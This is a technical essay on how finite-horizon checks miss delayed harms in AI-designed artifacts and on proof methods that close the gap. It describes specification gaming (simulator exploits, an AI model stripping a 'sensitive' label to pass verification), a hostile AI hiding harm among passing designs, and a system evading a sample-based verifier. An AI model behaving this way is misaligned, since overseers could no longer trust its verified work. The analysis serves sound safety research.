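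To get the probability, note that a harmless design with score x comes top only if the other 9,899 harmless designs and all ten late-harm designs score below x. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal score falls below x. Adding up over all 9,900 harmless designs and all values of x gives:

*P(a harmless design comes top) = ∫ 9,900 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹⁸⁹⁹ Φ(x − 3)¹⁰ dx ≈ 0.14*

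The top-scoring design is therefore harmful about 86 per cent of the time, even though the check worked perfectly and removed nine-tenths of the harmful designs.

The assumption that does the work is the advantage of three standard deviations. The same calculation with smaller advantages gives:

| Average advantage of late-harm designs (standard deviations) | Chance that the top scorer is harmful |
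|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 86% |

Three standard deviations is a large gap, since it means the average late-harm design outscores more than 99 per cent of the harmless ones. This could happen if the score depends mostly on cost and the harm comes from leaving out an expensive stabiliser. It would not happen if the score measured something unrelated to ageing, such as colour. If sturdy designs both score well and last well, selection makes the winner safer than a random pick. The result also depends on the normal distribution, which makes extreme scores very rare. With a distribution that produces more of them, one of the 9,900 harmless designs would win more often.

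Under these assumptions, searching more candidates makes the top scorer more likely to be harmful. With a million candidates in the same proportions, it is harmful more than 99 per cent of the time.

### Evidence from circuits, games and solar panels

An early experiment with evolved hardware shows how closely a search can fit a design to its test. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a 1996 search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit ran on a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire, and it had to use at most 100 cells and no clock, which many people thought impossible. Thompson started with 50 random wirings, tested each on the real chip with ten half-second bursts of sound, and bred the next generation mainly from the better performers. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit told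 the tones apart perfectly.

Thompson's evolved circuit used only 32 cells. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them at a constant value. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range it was exposed to during evolution, but its output became unsteady outside that range. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent.

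The search tested circuits on a real chip rather than in a simulator, so a faulty world model cannot have caused the problem. It used whatever helped on that chip at those temperatures, and the score did not reward circuits for working elsewhere. A circuit this sensitive to its physical surroundings might also be sensitive to ageing, which a five-second test would not reveal. As a remedy, Thompson proposed scoring each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He had some reason for optimism, because after the move another 100 generations were enough to restore perfect performance.

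When the test is a simulation, a search can also exploit its errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, from 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, which does not work in the real game. In another, agents meant to learn combat in StarCraft II ran out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, which raised their score. Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often this happens. They regard such behaviour as commonplace, however, and argue that newer models can make it worse.

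*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes a Google project in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates shapes for solar panels. A simulator scored each shape by the energy it would collect. The first search found structures that scored about four times as high as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air, so the team added a test that every panel connects to the ground. The next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator's light rays passed through these, so they cast no shadow. After the team fixed that too, the best remaining design had five times the panel area of a flat plate and collected 2.3 times as much energy, only 2.9 per cent more than a shape that people had designed in 2012.

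The researchers caught these exploits because a coding agent and a human expert examined the winning designs, and a floating panel is plainly impossible. It is harder to object to a design that is fitted to the period of the test. The simulator covered a single day in Boston, 21 June 2011. One of the final designs has partitions that lean south by exactly 19 degrees, the angle between the noon sun and the vertical that day. In late December the angle is about 66 degrees. Brenner and colleagues say they used one day for illustration, and none of their patches would remove the tilt because it breaks no law of physics.

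None of these designs did harm after a delay. They show that a search will exploit a narrow scope or a faulty simulator, and the chess programs show that it will exploit a time limit. The idea that a search would select for late harm in AI-designed materials or organisms is still an inference from these cases.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Researchers who study AI agents came across delayed effects while trying to prevent side effects. They wanted an agent to carry out its task without needless damage, and without anyone having to list every kind of damage in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do this by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

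*total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state)*

Here d measures how far the actual state departs from a baseline, and β sets how heavily the departure counts. The penalty's effect depends greatly on the baseline. One possible baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated world where a vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earned a reward for taking the vase off the belt. Under several versions of the penalty, it collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

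The stepwise inaction baseline from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids this by comparing the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once, when it removes the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back.

This baseline fails to penalise delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. One step later the vase is intact, so there is no breakage to penalise. By the time it breaks, the agent's latest action makes no difference, so the vase is broken in the baseline too and the agent is never penalised.

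The remedy is an inaction rollout. The computer takes both states, with and without the latest action, and simulates each forward on the assumption that the agent does nothing more. The vase breaks in one future and not in the other, so the agent pays immediately. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later time step, and Krakovna and colleagues point out that this misses anything that happens afterwards. Their own version compares the futures at every later step, but multiplies the weight by a discount factor γ, below 1, for each step. If a permanent harm begins n steps ahead, its total weight is:

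*(1 − γ)(γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + γⁿ⁺² + …) = γⁿ*

This formula has no cut-off, but it still favours designs whose harms come later. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a harm that begins after a year has about 2.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a harm that begins after thirty years has practically none. For the thirty-year harm to have even half the weight of an immediate one, γ would have to be about 0.99994.

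Rollouts can also fail to make an agent prevent a delayed harm it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper from Krakovna's group, describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this and penalises the agent for opening the door. But once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommends going back to a baseline that runs from the start.

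That revives the incentive to undo good work, as with the rescued vase. In a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, Flo describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding this kind of offsetting. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider the problem unsolved. They also warn that doing nothing can be an unsafe baseline, since a driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash.

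A design avoids some of these difficulties. The liner takes no actions after installation, so there is only one decision to score, and the natural comparison is between a world with the liner and one without it. That comparison is an inaction rollout, and it needs a good simulator. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator because their worlds were tiny grids. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the rollout has to be long enough to include the delayed effects, which for a liner means choosing T.

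### Would it help to leave the designer no choice?

A search can select for delayed harm without any bad intent, but bad intent would make the problem worse. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the objection that a highly intelligent AI system could hide dangerous effects in designs that pass verification. A hostile system that knew which ten of the 9,910 passing liners were harmful could return one of them.

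One possible reply is to remove the system's choice of design. The company could demand a proof that the design is the only one that meets the request, for instance because it is the cheapest liner that passes the check. The system could then only return that liner or refuse.

This would prevent a hostile system from picking its favourite among the passing designs, but it would not prevent selection for delayed harm. When designs are scored on cost, the top scorer is the cheapest liner that passes, and in the worked example that liner is harmful 86 per cent of the time. The proof of uniqueness would show only that no cheaper liner passes. A specification so strict that only one design satisfies it has the same weakness, because a one-year check does not test for harm in the second year, however few designs pass it.

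A cap on choice works better if it weakens the link between a design's score and its selection. If the company draws the winner by lottery from all 9,910 passing designs, the chance of harm returns to 0.1 per cent, but the company gets an average liner. A compromise is to hold the lottery among the top 1 per cent, or 99 designs. About seven of the ten late-harm designs would be in that group, so the chance of harm is around 7.5 per cent. With the top 10 per cent, it falls to about 1 per cent. AI researchers call this approach quantilization, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* criticises it because the system will still sometimes choose harmful actions.

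The company could also limit a hostile system to choosing from 100 passing designs drawn at random. The system could then do harm only if the draw included at least one of the ten harmful designs, which has a probability of just under 10 per cent. In general, a free choice among k randomly drawn designs multiplies the original risk by at most k.

All these figures depend on the 0.1 per cent, which the company wouldn't know, because a check that stops at T can't show how many passing designs become harmful after T. If half of the passing designs do, even a fair lottery picks a harmful liner half the time. And if the hostile system also generates the candidates, it can fill the list with late-harm designs before the draw.

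## When does a finite check prove safety for all time?

A finite check can prove that an artifact will never do harm, but showing a long run of harmless days is not enough. The check must either cover every state the artifact can reach or show that no single step leads from a safe state to a harmful one. Computer scientists developed both methods for chips and software, whose world models consist of definite states and the permitted steps between them.

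A repeating system shows why the first method can work. Suppose that a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red, and that its present state alone determines the next. Every step after the third repeats one already checked, so checking three steps is enough to prove that the light will never show red and green together. Most systems have far more states, and outside events can change which state comes next.

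### Searching every path of k steps

Bounded model checking is a way to search all the paths such a system could take, up to a fixed length. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, survey the method, which Biere's group had proposed in 1999. The user picks a number of steps, k, and "unrolls" the system by writing out one copy of its state for each step. Write I(s) for "s is a starting state", T(s, s′) for "s′ can follow s", and H(s) for "s is harmful". The question is then whether any states make this formula true:

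*I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (H(s₀) ∨ H(s₁) ∨ … ∨ H(sₖ))*

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The formula is true when the path begins at a starting state, each later state can follow the one before, and at least one state is harmful. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy the formula. If it finds some, they describe a path to harm, which an engineer can use to correct the design. If it shows that none exist, no path of k steps or fewer leads to harm.

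Biere and colleagues give the example of two programs that must never use a shared resource, such as a printer, at the same time. Two digits describe the state, with a 1 for each program that is using the printer. The system starts at 00, can move to 01 or 10, and then returns to 00. Suppose a bug also lets it move from 10 to 11. The solver finds no error within one step (k = 1), but within two steps (k = 2) it finds the path 00, 10, 11.

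A simulator follows one path at a time and could easily miss a rare mistake, whereas the solver checks every path of the chosen length. But each extra step adds another copy of the system to the formula. In 2003, Biere and colleagues found that on typical hardware designs the method usually could not reach faults more than about 80 steps deep in a reasonable time. Solvers have improved since then, but finding no fault in k steps still proves safety only for those steps, unless someone can show that k steps are enough to expose any fault.

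### How many steps are enough?

A completeness threshold is a number of steps for which a system with no violation within that many steps will never have one. Every system with finitely many states has such a threshold, as Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2004) explain in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*. The smallest threshold is no help, because anyone who could work it out would already know whether the system was safe. It is zero for a safe system and the length of the shortest path to harm for an unsafe one.

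Researchers therefore settle for a larger number that depends only on how the states connect. One candidate is the diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest paths from one reachable state to another. For a harm predicate, it is enough to consider the shortest paths that begin at a starting state. If the system can reach a harmful state, it can do so within the length of the longest such path, so a clean check of that length proves safety for all time.

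The diameter is hard to compute. To confirm that it is at most 50, a solver would have to show that for every path of 51 steps there exists a path of 50 or fewer to the same final state. An ordinary SAT solver can't directly handle a question of the form "for every … there exists …". It can be used to find the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice. The user asks for such a path of length k and raises k until there isn't one.

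The recurrence diameter is also a valid threshold, because a shortest path never contains a loop, but it can be far larger than necessary. For example, if a pump controller has 1,000 settings and can jump from any setting to any other, its diameter is 1, since every setting is one step away, but its recurrence diameter is 999.

Some real systems have small thresholds. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of hardware components in which about a quarter had a diameter below 20. But a circuit with n on-off memory elements can have 2ⁿ states, so 40 elements allow about a trillion. Counters are the leading cause of extremely long loop-free paths in hardware, because they pass through every value before they repeat. More complicated specifications can have even larger thresholds. Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *On the magnitude of completeness thresholds in bounded model checking* (2012)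 that for a broad class of these specifications, the threshold grows either linearly or exponentially.

Anything that builds up slowly, such as the timing error in a Patriot battery or an additive in tank water, behaves like a counter. The shortest path to a harmful state is then the entire build-up, so the harms that a short check is most likely to miss also make the completeness threshold large.

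### The counter in the Boeing 787

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an urgent directive about the Boeing 787 (Federal Register, 2015). Boeing had found in laboratory testing that a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a failsafe mode. If an airline had switched on all four main units at the same time, they would fail at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA warned that the pilots could lose control. It ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, until the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required new software that made this unnecessary.

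The 2015 directive does not give the counter's size, but the arithmetic fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second. Such a counter runs from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. If it starts at zero, it runs out of positive values after 2³¹ ticks:

*2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds ≈ 248.5 days*

On the next tick it typically wraps round to −2,147,483,648.

Suppose an engineer models this counter with one step per tick and checks ten million steps, more than 100,000 times the depth that solvers could usually reach in 2003. Each tick is a hundredth of a second, so the check covers 100,000 seconds, or under 28 hours. It finds no fault, but it covers less than half of one per cent of the time before the counter overflows.

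Induction finds the fault in a single step. To prove that the counter is never negative, the engineer first confirms that its starting value, zero, isn't negative. The solver then checks whether every non-negative value is followed by another non-negative value. It finds one exception, 2,147,483,647, which is followed by −2,147,483,648. The bounded check had to count up from zero, but the induction step can start from any value that satisfies the claim, including the last one before the overflow.

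An exception of this kind does not always mean that the system is faulty, because the system might never reach the state in question. This counter, however, passes through every value, so it will reach that state if the power stays on. If the software held the counter at its maximum instead of letting it wrap round, the induction step would succeed, and a one-step check would prove that the counter never becomes negative.

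### Proving that a liner stays below its limit

A claim can be true for all time and still fail the induction step. The tank liner from the earlier sections shows how this happens and what to do about it. Let m be the additive left in the polymer, in micrograms per litre of water in the tank, and let w be the concentration in the water. Suppose that each day one per cent of the remaining additive moves into the water, while half of what was already in the water leaves with the day's supply:

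*w′ = 0.5w + 0.01m*

*m′ = 0.99m*

The liner starts with m = 40 and w = 0, and the limit for w is 1. In this model the concentration peaks at about 0.76 on day 6 and then falls forever, so the liner is safe.

The claim "w is at most 1" nevertheless fails the induction step, because the solver can choose clean water and a liner with 1,000 micrograms of additive left, which would put the water at 10 the next day. No real run of this model includes such a liner, but the claim doesn't exclude it.

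The usual remedy is to find an invariant, a stronger claim that holds at the start and does pass the induction step. It must also imply that the concentration is within the limit. The claim "m is at most 40 and w is at most 1" meets all these conditions. It is true at the start. After any step, m is still at most 40 because it only falls, and w is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.9. This proves, without a simulation, that the concentration stays within the limit for any number of years.

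Finding a suitable invariant can take a lot of insight, but *k*-induction sometimes removes the need to find one. The user assumes that the claim has held for *k* consecutive states, rather than just the current one, and checks whether it must hold in the next. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) developed induction-based methods of this sort for systems with finitely many states in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*.

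For the liner, this works at k = 7. If seven daily readings in a row are within the limit, the eighth must be too, because by the seventh reading the concentration has stopped rising, whatever the starting amounts were. Six readings are not enough, because a liner that starts with 53 micrograms in clean water passes six and then just exceeds the limit on the seventh. So if the actual liner's first seven readings are within the limit and the induction step holds, the water will never exceed the limit. Simulating a whole year without the induction step would show only that the water stays within the limit for that year.

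In a finite system, k-induction eventually proves every true claim of this kind if the solver considers only paths without repeated states. But Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) note in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* that in the worst case k is as large as the completeness threshold. They also report that related methods tried by Kenneth McMillan finished before the threshold in all his examples.

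Real liners release additives continuously rather than once a day. For continuous systems, control engineers use barrier certificates. A barrier certificate is a function B of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- B is negative in every starting state.
- B is positive in every harmful state.
- Wherever B is zero, it is falling.

The system cannot get from a starting state to a harmful one without B rising through zero, which the third condition rules out. For a continuous version of the liner, the rate of change of w is 0.01m − 0.5w, and B = w − 1 is a barrier certificate. When the water is exactly at the limit, the polymer adds at most 0.4 micrograms per litre per day while the outflow removes 0.5, so the concentration must fall. For complicated systems, engineers use computers to search for a suitable B, often among polynomials. If the search fails, the system may still be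 safe. When random disturbances affect the system, similar arguments bound the probability of harm.

Like other proofs, invariants and barrier certificates are easier to check than to find, so the company can leave finding them to the AI system. Requiring one would also rule out designs that delay harm until just after the horizon. The thickened liner that first exceeds its limit on day 366 passes a one-year check, but it has no invariant that implies the limit, because the breach occurs in the model.

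### Covering every size as well as every time

A proof for all time can still have a narrow scope. This problem also arises in software, where a program may have to handle lists of any length. Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, explains that bounded checks limit both the number of program steps and the size of the input. For example, a proof that covers lists of up to ten items does not guarantee that the program will handle a list of eleven safely.

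The diameter does not help with a program that accepts lists of any length, because such a program has infinitely many states. For this reason, *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs* (2023) rejects the existing definitions of a completeness threshold for these programs. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, instead call a set of input sizes a completeness threshold if a proof for those sizes implies a proof for every size.

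Their example is a program that sorts a list by swapping neighbouring items that are out of order, then reads one item. The program could read memory beyond the end of the list, a common error that attackers often exploit. One version skips lists with fewer than two items, stops comparing at the last pair, and then reads the first item. For this version, checking lists of exactly two items is enough. The loop stops at the same place relative to the end whatever the list's length, so an overrun in a list of a million items would also occur in a list of two.

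The threshold need not be large. If the program read the sixth item at the end instead of the first, lists of two to five items would cause an error and longer lists would not. A check of lists with exactly 100 items would miss the error. So far, Reinhard's results cover only programs that go through arrays without allocating or freeing memory.

A similar shortcut sometimes exists for physical scope. If warmer water always draws more additive out of the liner in the model, a proof at 35 °C also covers every cooler tank. But a proof for a small number of copies may not cover a larger number. Chlorofluorocarbons from a thousand refrigerators had no measurable effect on ozone, but worldwide emissions depleted the ozone layer.

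A recent experiment with AI-written designs shows how quickly the computation needed for a check grows as both bounds increase. Cunha (2026), in *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write the rules that coordinate the parts of an application. For example, one application had to keep sensitive messages out of a store for failed messages. A program called the Alloy Analyzer then looked for a sequence of actions that broke the safety rule, and any such sequence went back to the model as feedback. A design counted as verified if the Analyzer found no violation within ten steps and with up to three entities of each type, such as three messages and three tags.

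Cunha also measured how long these checks took on a laptop, using designs written by hand. The times below, in seconds, are for one design from each of the three applications:

| Entities of each type | Steps | Failed-message store | Course management | Evidence sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.4 | 34.8 | 42.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.4 | 745.5 | 164.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
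| 3 | 12 | 1.8 | 233.2 | 256.7 |

In the twelve designs that Cunha tested, adding one entity of each type multiplied the checking time by up to 21, and adding one step multiplied it by up to 3.7. Between 8 and 12 steps, the time to check the course management design grew about 2.5-fold per step. If that rate continued, a check of 20 steps would take about four days and a check of 30 steps about a century. Five measurements are weak evidence for this projection, but they suggest that a faster computer would allow only a few more steps. An inductive proof could remove the limit on steps, although the limit on entities would remain.

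Checks with small bounds were still useful. GPT-5.5 received only the safety rule in nine runs. It produced a verified design on the first attempt in seven of them, and the Analyzer found a mistake in the other two. The same checks often exposed subtle mistakes in Cunha's hand-written designs.

Some of the verified designs had a fault that checking with a larger bound would not reveal. In two of the three runs for the failed-message store, GPT-5.5 satisfied the rule by removing the "sensitive" label from the messages. The store then never contains a message labelled sensitive, however long it runs, but it may well contain sensitive data.

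### What no checking procedure can decide

No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever do harm. This follows from a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953, which applies to any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

No checker can always tell whether a program does harm. Suppose that one could. For any program A, one could write a new program that runs A in isolation and then, if A finishes, opens the valves of a chemical plant. The new program does harm exactly when A finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

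Rice's theorem still allows us to prove that a particular program is safe. A checker can be reliable if it sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with fixed memory has finitely many states and therefore a completeness threshold, though the threshold may be far too large to reach in practice.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to AI systems that rewrite themselves. The preprint represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. It assumes that the result depends only on what the program computes, not on how it is written, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under these assumptions, no procedure can decide for every program whether its safety status will survive the next modification.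 The proof uses Rice's theorem again, because whether a program keeps its safety status is itself a property of what it computes. The preprint also assumes that a program that never produces any output is unsafe, which is odd for a test of harm, but the proof also works if such programs count as safe and remain safe after modification.

A second theorem in the preprint concerns a verifier that checks a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at every stage and approves the system if all that behaviour is correct. For such a verifier, there is a sequence of self-modifications in which every version is approved but unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita constructs the sequence by making each version behave correctly on exactly the inputs that the verifier will check and incorrectly on all the others. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that such a sequence is unlikely to arise by accident. But a search that keeps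 whatever passes the check could make it more likely.

This theorem applies only to verifiers that judge a system by samples of its behaviour. A verifier that can read the system's rules does not need samples. The induction step for the 787 counter, for example, covered more than two billion values without running the counter, because the solver worked from the rule for the next value. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in claiming that every verifier that finishes in finite time is limited to samples.

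According to the preprint, its first result also no longer applies if designers restrict the changes a system may make to itself, although this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. For example, a heating controller might rewrite its schedule every night but have to send every command through a fixed component that cuts off the heat at 30 °C. The schedule can keep changing for ever, and the limit will still hold as long as the controller cannot alter that component. Living artifacts are harder to restrict. An engineered microbe changes through mutation, and nobody can limit it to an approved list of mutations.

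Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates provably safe AI, responds to arguments from undecidability in general by saying that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. This is a good answer to Rice's theorem. The water company doesn't need a procedure that gives the right verdict on every conceivable liner. It can reject any liner that comes without a proof of safety, though this also rules out some safe liners that are too complicated to prove safe.

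Omohundro's answer works less well for harm outside the designed system. A programmer can design a controller that provably never runs two motors in opposite directions, since that depends only on the controller. To prove that none of the controller's ordinary messages will trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, the programmer would also need a model of that database. A designer of synthetic DNA would need a model of the organisms the DNA might affect, which is much harder to get.

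### The proof depends on what is in the model

An invariant removes the time limit from a claim, but the claim is still about the world model. Suppose the engineer had modelled the 787's counter as a whole number with no largest value. Adding one to a non-negative whole number always gives another, so the induction step succeeds. The engineer would have a correct proof that the counter never becomes negative in the model, but the aircraft would still lose power after 248 days.

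The proof for the liner has the same weakness. It depends on m never rising, which is true in the model because nothing there makes more additive. If chlorine in the water slowly broke down the polymer itself, and the fragments began to include the additive in the fifth year, the water could exceed the limit even though every step of the proof remained valid. A longer horizon would not help, because the proof already covers all time. The company would have to add the breakdown reaction to the model and look for a new invariant, and there might not be one.

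## How does a guarantee weaken when the model is noisy or incomplete?

The proof that the tank liner will always stay within its limit assumed that each day's state exactly determines the next. In a real tank, water use and temperature vary, and people occasionally make mistakes. This randomness can mean that the guarantee holds only for a limited time.

Suppose that every year carries at least a 1 per cent chance of failure, whatever has happened before. Write δ for this minimum chance per step. Then:

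*P(no failure in n steps) ≤ (1 − δ)ⁿ*

With δ = 0.01, the chance of survival is at most 74 per cent after 30 years, 37 per cent after 100 years and less than 1 per cent after 500. It keeps falling towards zero, so no correct certificate can guarantee a useful chance of surviving for ever.

An invariant may still hold if the noise has a known maximum size. But many models use Gaussian noise (the bell curve), which gives even arbitrarily large disturbances a small chance of happening. Steinhardt and Tedrake point out in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* that a system that recovers only from small disturbances will then eventually fail with probability 1, so they ask how likely it is to fail within a fixed time.

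### A bound that grows with time

Their method uses a barrier function B, which gives every state a danger score. In its simplest form it has three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after one step is at most c higher than its present value.

If the system starts in state x₀, the chance of harm within T steps is then at most:

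*B(x₀) + cT*

To see why, suppose the system is frozen when it first does harm. The average score across runs starts at B(x₀) and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most B(x₀) + cT. No run has a negative score, and every run that ended in harm has a frozen score of at least 1. If 20 per cent of runs ended in harm, for example, the average would be at least 0.2. The share of harmful runs therefore cannot exceed the average score, which is at most B(x₀) + cT.

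If B(x₀) = 0.001 and c = 0.00001 per hour, the chance of harm in the first year (8,760 hours) is at most 0.001 + 0.0876, or about 9 per cent. The bound reaches 1 after 99,900 hours, or about 11.4 years. From then on it gives no information, since every probability is at most 1, and the artifact may still be sound.

If c were zero, the bound would stay at B(x₀) indefinitely. But Steinhardt and Tedrake explain that, for a smooth system, no function B achieves c = 0 unless the noise falls to zero near the point where the system settles.

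The bound can also stop guaranteeing safety long before the system is likely to fail. Steinhardt and Tedrake modelled a controller balancing a pendulum upright for 360,000 steps, or one hour. They proved that, for a fairly large range of starting positions and speeds, the chance of the pendulum tilting more than 30 degrees in that time was below one in 1,000. A separate estimate from a simplified model put the chance as low as one in ten billion.

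They also studied a wheel with spokes but no rim, a standard model of walking, as it rolls down a slope of random steepness. An earlier calculation had found that the wheel stops after about 643,600 impacts on average. Using the barrier method and a simplified version of the noise, they could prove only that the wheel has at most a 50 per cent chance of stopping within 12,647 impacts. With the original noise, they could prove this for only 50 impacts. An engineer who can guarantee safety for only a short time should therefore look for a better proof before rejecting the design.

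### What newer bounds add

Some of the slack comes from adding the same c at every step. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, revive a tighter bound that Harold Kushner derived in the 1960s. It applies if the expected rise in B shrinks as B grows, and has stopped by the time B reaches 1. In continuous time, with β as the largest rate of increase, the chance of harm is then at most:

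*1 − (1 − B(x₀))e^(−βT)*

With the same numbers as before, this gives an upper bound on the risk of 8.5 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after 11.4 years and 93 per cent after thirty. The bound never quite reaches 100 per cent, but at 93 per cent it gives little assurance of safety.

*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) offers a more substantial improvement. It calculates how far noise is likely to push a system from its noise-free path. An engineer then shrinks the safe region by that margin and checks that the noise-free system stays inside what is left. This check doesn't involve probabilities, so ordinary proof methods can handle it.

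In "contractive" systems, two runs that start apart move closer together under the same conditions. The water in the lined tank behaves like this, because half of any excess leaves each day. For such systems the margin grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the horizon T. In one of the paper's test systems, with a 0.1 per cent risk of failure, the formula gives a margin of about 1.41 for a horizon of 10 time units and 1.70, about a fifth more, for a horizon of 10,000.

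Doubling the margin to 3.4 would extend the same guarantee to more than 10³² time units. That figure is not credible for a real machine, because it assumes that the noise follows the bell curve exactly, even for disturbances far larger than anyone has measured.

In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) proved upper bounds on a system's chance of staying safe. In one example, a quantity starts 0.9 below its limit and moves up or down by a random amount of up to 1 at each step. They proved that its chance of staying within the limit for ten steps is at most 51.4 per cent, and simulations gave 47.9 per cent. Their earlier conditions could not handle this case with ordinary polynomials, because those conditions required a bounded function and the quantity can fall indefinitely.

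An upper bound on the chance that a design stays safe helps to interpret a weak guarantee. If a company can prove only that this chance is at least 40 per cent, the design may be bad or the proof may underestimate its safety. A proof that the chance is at most 51 per cent shows that the design is bad and the company needs a new one.

### When risk fades quickly enough

The chance of survival need not fall to zero if the yearly risk keeps shrinking. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance of ever failing is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 per cent. The years after the tenth add less than 0.002 percentage points, so a ten-year check would cover nearly all the risk.

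Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, make this idea rigorous. They look for a non-negative function V whose expected value falls at a rate of at least Λ times its present value. If V is at least 1 in every harmful state, then:

*P(harm at or after time T) ≤ V(x₀) / e^(ΛT)*

The user chooses an acceptably small tail probability ε, finds the time T at which the bound on the tail falls to ε, and verifies the system only up to T. The chance that harm ever occurs is then at most the bound for the period up to T, plus ε.

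One of their examples is a population that shrinks on average, with random fluctuations proportional to its size. It starts at 1, and harm means reaching 2. The function x³/8 works here because it equals 1/8 at the start and 1 at the danger level, and its expected value keeps falling. The team's solver bounded the chance of harm after time T by 0.12498/e^T. This bound falls to one in 100,000 when T is the natural logarithm of 12,498, or about 9.4 time units. Solving the model exactly gives a 1 in 32 chance that the population ever reaches 2, and almost all of that risk falls before the cut-off.

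A second example is a damped spring that random pushes disturb. It starts near position −2, almost at rest, and harm means reaching a speed of 2.25 in one direction. Feng and colleagues chose T = 6 and obtained:

*0.196124 + 3.80070/e⁹ ≈ 0.1966*

The first term bounds the risk up to time 6, and the second bounds the risk after that. An older method that dealt with all time at once gave 0.2654.

In the spring example, the calculation stops following the spring once it leaves the modelled region, which excludes a disc around the resting point. So the 19.7 per cent does not cover what happens after the spring has settled. The random Gaussian pushes never fade, so they would eventually throw the spring back out, though with pushes this weak this would take an immensely long time.

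The method can usually cover an artifact's whole future only if the noise fades as the artifact settles down, as it does for the shrinking population. Random variation in the liner's leaching would fade as the additive ran out, but the noise from ladder scratches would not.

The danger can also recede while the noise persists. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates that a property holds over unlimited time with at least a chosen probability. Its running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and changes by anything from −2 to +1 at each step. If the walk passes 100, it stops there for good. The steps never get smaller, but on average they lead away from 100, and a short calculation shows that the chance of ever passing it is below one in 10⁶⁰. An engineered microbe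 has neither fading noise nor receding danger, since its mutations do not fade with age and may well favour growth over the function people rely on.

### When the model itself may be wrong

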